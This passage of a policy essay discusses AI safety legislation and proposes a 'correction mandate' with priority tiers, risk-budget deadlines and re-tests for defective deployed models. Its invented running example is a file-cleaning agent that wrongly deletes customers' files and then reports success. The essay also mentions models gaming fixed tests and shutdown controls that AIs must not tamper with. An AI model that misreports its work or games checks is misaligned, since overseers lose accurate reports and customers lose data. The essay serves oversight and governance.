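Supporters of private evaluators argue that government can't keep up with the technology. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive market of evaluators who would answer for real-world results. But competition could also weaken evaluations, because a developer may choose a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Federal licensing would limit this, and the bill requires an annual report to Congress on how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic's draft has a weaker safeguard, a ban on payment that depends on the result.

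In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups asks the government to set the standards itself and to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that voluntary openness extends only as far as companies allow. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy makes the more modest case that companies should have to show they have done due diligence before a powerful system goes into wide use. It is hard for the government to recruit enough evaluators, because developers want to hire the same people who can test frontier models.

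Industry groups object to the access that any serious evaluation needs. NetChoice, a trade association, said the audits and data-sharing in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. As with AISI's re-test, strict security rules would be a better response than reducing access.

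### State laws

The sharpest dispute over the July version of the FRONTIER Act was about its proposed ban on new state requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. ARI objected that the ban would apply immediately, while the federal system of private evaluators would take years to set up. In the meantime, there might have been neither new state requirements nor a working federal system.

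Companies that operate nationwide have an interest in a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel on December 1 that conflicting requirements would burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a provision overriding state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that another panellist, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doing so would remove much of the disagreement between companies and states.

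Trahan's revision moves towards that position by keeping state laws that protect people more than federal law does. All three congressional proposals now leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic has said that the wording on state laws in its own draft was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

California may act before Congress does. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended letting the state order the shutdown of an AI model in an emergency, and requiring companies to build shutdown controls their own AIs cannot tamper with. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the recommendations. In Congress, a bill that Trump opposed would need enough votes to override his veto, and Wiblin doubts that they exist yet.

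A California order would be simple to apply if it only cut off users in the state. OpenAI blocked a whole country in a day, and sorting users by location is much easier than sorting them by nationality. But blocking Californian users would not stop an agent running on a server in Texas from attacking a computer in Australia. To stop that, the state would have to order the company to shut the model down everywhere, and the company would probably ask a court whether California has that power.

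## How a correction mandate for AI could be written

A European Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the AI Act sets no deadline for developers of general-purpose models to correct a less serious defect, and no test that the corrected model must pass. A correction mandate would legally require the developer to correct a confirmed defect by a deadline and to show, by passing a test, that the correction works.

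Researchers have already proposed some parts of a correction mandate, including types of correction, questions for sorting reports, and rules for when to test again. The priority tiers, deadlines and pass marks suggested here are illustrations and don't come from any bill. In the example, which is also invented, an outside evaluator finds that an AI agent that clears space on customers' computers occasionally deletes files it should have kept, then reports that everything went well. The defect is latent because most customers wouldn't notice a missing file until they needed it.

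### What the developer could be ordered to do

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the ways of limiting a model already in use into five types. The last column applies them to the invented agent.

| Type | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | For the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| User limits | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Admit only customers with working backups |
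| Access limits | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Cap the number of sessions a day |
| Feature limits | Filter outputs; restrict how far the model acts on its own | Block its delete commands |
| Use limits | Ban high-stakes uses; restrict access to other software | Ban its use on medical records |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Withdraw the agent |

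Most of these are interim restrictions, because the model still has the defect. How well each one works depends on the fault. A cap on sessions could seriously hinder someone who needs thousands of answers for a disinformation campaign. For the file agent, halving the number of sessions only halves the number of lost files. Blocking delete commands prevents nearly all the losses, but makes the product less useful to customers.

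A developer can combine several types of correction. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap months later. In another, an automatic limit suspends most access when customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, and the night staff then shut the model down completely without waking the chief executive. A company can act that fast only if it has decided beforehand who may order a shutdown.

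Later work covers what can go wrong during such a response. A company may blame the wrong component, so *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording which version of the model, instructions and safety filter were active, because a fault in any of them can look like an ordinary limitation of the model. A company may also be unable to return to an earlier version if other software has come to depend on the new one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that the AI system should then take no further safety-relevant actions until rollback and shutdown work again. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists deployment corrections among the field's unsolved technical problems.

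Developers could prepare for all this voluntarily, but at least one large company had written little of it down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for its mechanism for dealing with new risks discovered after release. The company had committed to updating its list of risk areas at least once a year, but it did not describe how discovering a risk in service would lead to a new analysis. A published framework may leave out what a company does in practice, so the score is better evidence that the company had not committed to such a process than that it was unable to carry one out.

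### Questions that set the priority tier

A regulator could sort AI defects with four questions, much as CISA's directive 26-04 does for software flaws:

- Could one failure kill or seriously injure someone, or do damage that nobody can undo?
- Has the defect already caused real harm outside a test?
- Can it occur in ordinary use or at the hands of any outsider, or does it take rare skill or access?
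- Do the safeguards on the product already stop it?

Two of these resemble questions in a reporting form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues developed after consulting 49 experts (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). One is whether a flaw has already caused harm, and the other is whether somebody with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which other questions appear on the form and where the report goes, but they do not set a deadline.

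| | Real harm has occurred | No known harm; ordinary use or any outsider | No known harm; rare skill or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Restrict within 24 hours | Restrict within 3 days | Correct within 30 days |
| Less serious | Correct within 14 days | Correct within 30 days | Correct in the next version |

If tests on the deployed product show that its safeguards stop the failure, the defect moves one column to the right, or to the next version if it is already in the last column. A defect that has caused real harm stays in its column, because the safeguards evidently failed at least once. The file agent's defect is serious, has caused no known harm and occurs in ordinary use, so the developer would have three days to restrict it.

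Severity is hard to judge from a test. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) introduces a scale that grades the worst action an agent took, with the top level for chains of actions that become more harmful at each step. This improves on counting passes and failures, since it showed that one defence with zero successful attacks had let through an action outside the agent's proper scope. But the files in a test are usually dummies, and deleting a dummy holiday photo is the same action as deleting a clinic's only record of a patient's allergies. The regulator would therefore also have to consider where customers use the product.

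It can be difficult to establish whether a developer's safeguards work. AISI's test of Mythos 5, for example, could neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's claim that its internal systems would have caught the attack. A mandate should require the developer to prove that its safeguards work, and should treat them as ineffective until the developer has done so.

### A worked deadline

The tier sets the deadline for the first response. To check whether that deadline is soon enough, the regulator can use the aviation method of dividing a fixed risk allowance by the risk added each day.

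Suppose the evaluator sees the agent wrongly delete files in 3 of 10,000 sessions in which a customer asks it to clear space. Customers run 200,000 such sessions a day, so at that rate the agent wrongly deletes files in about 60 of them. Most of these losses matter little, because the customer has a copy or no longer needs the file. If 1 in 1,000 of these failures leads to serious harm, the expected number of serious harms is 60/1,000 = 0.06 a day.

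With a budget of 0.1 expected harms, the developer has 0.1/0.06 = 1.7 days, or 40 hours. The three-day tier would be too slow, so the regulator should apply whichever limit comes first. If the developer blocks delete commands for all but a few customers, who account for 5% of sessions, exposure falls by 95%, expected harm falls to 0.003 a day, and the budget lasts 33 days.

The result depends heavily on the chance that a failure causes serious harm, which is the figure the evaluator knows least about.

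| Failures that cause serious harm | Expected harms a day | Time with no restriction | Time with 95% less exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 17 days | 333 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 40 hours | 33 days |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 4 hours | 3.3 days |

The failure rate is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.006% to 0.088%. Combining the ends of that range with the top and bottom rows of the table gives an unrestricted deadline of under an hour and a half to 81 days. No regulator could defend a date in that range as precise. The calculation is more useful for showing that the developer should restrict the agent at once, because a one-day delay would use up 0.06 of the budget and leave 13 days for the correction instead of 33.

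The 33-day estimate is also right only if the exempt customers are typical, which is unlikely. A developer would probably exempt the customers who most need the service, such as hospitals, and a lost file may do the most damage there. If a failure at an exempt customer is ten times as likely to cause serious harm as a failure elsewhere, that 5% of sessions accounts for about a third of the total risk, and the budget lasts about five days.

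Better data could narrow the estimate quickly. If the developer traced 300 failures through to the affected customers and found no serious harm, the 3/n rule would put the chance that a failure causes serious harm below about 1 in 100. Getting it below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 failures. At 60 failures a day, it would take 5 days to collect 300 and 50 days to collect 3,000, but if the agent has already been in use for 50 days, the records of past sessions should contain about 3,000. The regulator should therefore first order the developer to search those records and contact the customers. This works only if the developer has kept the records, so a mandate would need a minimum retention period, which would reduce customers' privacy somewhat.

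Somebody also has to choose the budget, and that choice is political as well as technical. If "serious harm" meant one death, a budget of 0.1 would be 30 times stricter than the three expected deaths the FAA allows while airlines wait for a correction. A stricter limit might be right for a product that only tidies files. The regulator should publish the budget before the first case.

### What the re-test would have to show

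The restriction should stay in force until the corrected model passes a re-test. The evaluator should write new cases for the re-test after the developer submits the correction, because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without losing the defect. For the file agent, these would include folder layouts, languages and instructions that were not in the original test. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) expect developers to optimise for any fixed set of tests, and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones. They think this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

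The evaluator also has to test the product that customers use, with the same instructions, filters and connected tools. Outsiders cannot currently confirm that they are testing the same product. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and found none that let an outsider verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures were the highest results from several internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The study used only public information, so a regulator with legal access could learn more.

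Verifying which version of an AI system is being re-tested seems to pose little technical difficulty. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a content hash, a code that is calculated from the version's files and changes if they do. A mandate could require developers to give the regulator a similar code for the weights, instructions and filters in use. The evaluator would check the code before and after the re-test, and it would not reveal the weights.

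The regulator should set the pass mark before the re-test begins. It might require 95% confidence that the file agent now fails less than a tenth as often as before, which means a rate below 0.003%. A run of 100,000 sessions without a failure would meet this standard. But a correction that cut the rate to 0.001%, a thirtieth of the original, would have only a 37% chance of passing that test. If the evaluator instead ran 300,000 sessions and allowed up to three failures, the standard of proof would be about the same and this correction would have a 65% chance of passing. The sessions would have to cover many different situations, or the failures would not be independent.

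For jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, a more practical pass mark than a failure rate or a total absence might be that a skilled team fails to find a new one within a set number of hours. A failure rate is a poor measure because attackers search for jailbreaks deliberately and reuse the ones they find. Requiring that none exist is no better, because experts widely agree that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks, says Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

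Next, the evaluator has to look for new faults. A developer could stop the file agent from deleting the wrong files by making it refuse to delete anything, or ask for confirmation so often that customers click "yes" without reading. Running the old and new versions on the same ordinary tasks would reveal the refusals, but only a trial with real people would show whether customers click carelessly.

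Finally, the same defect may exist in other models. The developer should test every model that shares the defective one's weights, training data or filters, including copies that other companies host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed a retirement date 143 days later. A correction that covered only the developer's own service could miss copies hosted elsewhere.

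Competitors also need to know about a flaw found in another developer's model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Their system lets a researcher send one report to several developers at once. Under a mandate, the regulator could forward the report and require each recipient to run the test and report the result. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026, which followed a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak in Fable 5, applied to only that company. The Irish Times notes that it did not cover OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable abilities.

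A pass should expire when the product changes enough. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, with thresholds that they describe as illustrative:

- A large shift in the model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component around the model, such as its instructions, filters or tools, would require the developer to log and disclose the change within a set time.

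The third trigger looks too weak for a model under a correction order. A small edit to the instructions could bring back the file agent's defect, so the developer should also have to repeat at least a short version of the re-test.

### Objections

The worked deadline depends on a harm rate, and AI developers have nothing comparable to aviation's decades of accident records from which to estimate one. The date may therefore be arbitrary, but the developer has to choose one anyway, and a calculation at least shows the assumptions behind it. Where the harm rate is unknown, the regulator can use a cautious default and allow more time if the developer's records justify it, much as Washington's Metro had to provide wheel measurements before returning its trains to service. Cautious defaults could put too many defects in the fastest tier, but the regulator could limit this by reserving the calculation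 for defects in the "serious" row.

A shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Software could run most of the 300,000 sessions for the file agent, since checking whether a file still exists takes no expertise, and specialists would be needed mainly to write the cases. Testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice would take far more skilled labour. The pool of evaluators is also smaller than it could be, because six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulation, rather than each developer, should provide a safe harbour for good-faith testing. This would bring in more academics, but it would not give them access to filters and records that only the developer holds.

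Short deadlines may also encourage superficial fixes. Security experts expected a proper fix for the Fable jailbreak to take weeks, with no guarantee against another jailbreak. A developer with three days will add a filter, because it cannot safely retrain a model in that time. The mandate should therefore set separate deadlines for the restriction and the correction. If the file agent's developer blocked delete commands at once, it would have up to 33 days to retrain the model. If the retrained model failed the re-test, the block would remain. A developer could also choose never to retrain if the filter itself passed the re-test, since a permanent limit can be a correction.

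### Users who depend on the model

Withdrawing a model can harm people who had nothing to do with the defect. When Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, few other products relied on them, but many more would rely on a model withdrawn today. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect themselves against the risks.

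O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. Contracts should let the developer restrict the model in an emergency, so that the developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that withdrawal should be a formal process, with a named officer responsible for the remaining risk and for repairing gaps in the service. These measures cost money, and a fallback that nobody has practised using may fail. In some uses, it may be safer not to rely on the AI model at all.

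A mandate should also start with the mildest restriction that keeps the risk within the budget. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a similar point about the June order in Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. He argued that a functioning administration would simply have asked Anthropic for more testing or safeguards before release. Agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier, according to people close to the matter, so more testing before release might not have found the jailbreak. But the government could have requested a new filter before ordering access cut off.

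Withdrawal is also expensive for the developer, even if every rival has the same duty. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a shared fund, like those shipowners use to spread large losses, that could cover some of the cost when a member has to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules to keep careful developers from paying for the mistakes of careless ones.

### Models that anyone can download

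The most serious gap in any mandate is that no order can recall weights people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with downloadable weights from their framework because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. If the file agent's weights were public and people used the copies at the same rate for two years, the uncorrected defect would cause about 44 serious harms (0.06 per day × 730 days).

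A regulator could still reach some of the copies. Running a large model for many customers takes a lot of computing power, and most large deployments run on cloud companies' machines. Those companies know who their customers are and can cut them off. A mandate could therefore require the original developer to publish a warning and a corrected version, and require cloud companies to stop hosting the old one. If cloud companies handled 80% of the sessions, such an order would make the risk budget last five times as long.

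However, hosts may run the corrected version differently. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Lower precision saves memory but can change a model's behaviour, so a model that passes a re-test on one host might fail it on another.

A correction order to hosts works much better against accidents than against misuse. Ordinary customers have no reason to keep a file agent that loses files, but someone seeking a model's help with a cyberattack would want to keep the defective version and run it privately. Ending 80% of the defective version's sessions might therefore remove almost none of the danger. The only effective check on such defects is a test before the developer publishes the weights. That test should be stricter than the one for a hosted model, because the risk budget has to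 cover the copies for as long as anyone uses them.

### What to publish

A detailed public report of a failure can teach attackers how to cause it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes its methods and findings but reserves the exact prompts, templates and code for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaw reports would attract attackers, and their system does not store the reports it sends.

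A mandate could follow the same pattern. The public notice would name the affected versions, the possible harm, the restriction and the deadline. The prompts would go only to the developer, the evaluator and other developers whose models might share the flaw. Outside researchers could not fully check the finding until the regulator released the details after the correction. There is little reason to delay releasing the details of a defect like the file agent's, because nobody gains much by making the agent lose files, and customers need to know which files to check.

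The developer must get the full details in every case. When American officials told Anthropic in June to roll back its models without explaining the threat, the company immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, according to an unnamed source quoted in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). Such secrecy delays the correction and does nothing to keep the method from attackers.

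### Whether resilience matters more

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on defences outside the model. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and say the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms. If they are right about availability, orders against individual developers will cover a shrinking share of the danger.

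The worked example supports part of their argument. If more customers kept backups, and that made a failure ten times less likely to cause serious harm, the unrestricted deadline would increase from 40 hours to 17 days. Backups would also protect people who use downloaded copies, whom no order can reach, and would help against defects nobody has found.

But getting customers to keep backups could take years, and the file agent would exceed its risk budget in two days. Resilience is also harder to turn into a legal duty. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* draws on the views of more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree on what the term means. Some took it to mean restoring damaged data, while others took it to mean controlling what agents can access or avoiding dependence on a single model.

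Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad portfolio of defences, so their argument is mainly about priorities. Money and skilled staff are limited, and a regulator that used them all on re-testing models would neglect measures that might prevent more harm. Some measures can support the correction of models and also strengthen other defences. For example, the mandate could require a hospital to show that it can restore a deleted file before the developer exempts it from the block on delete commands.
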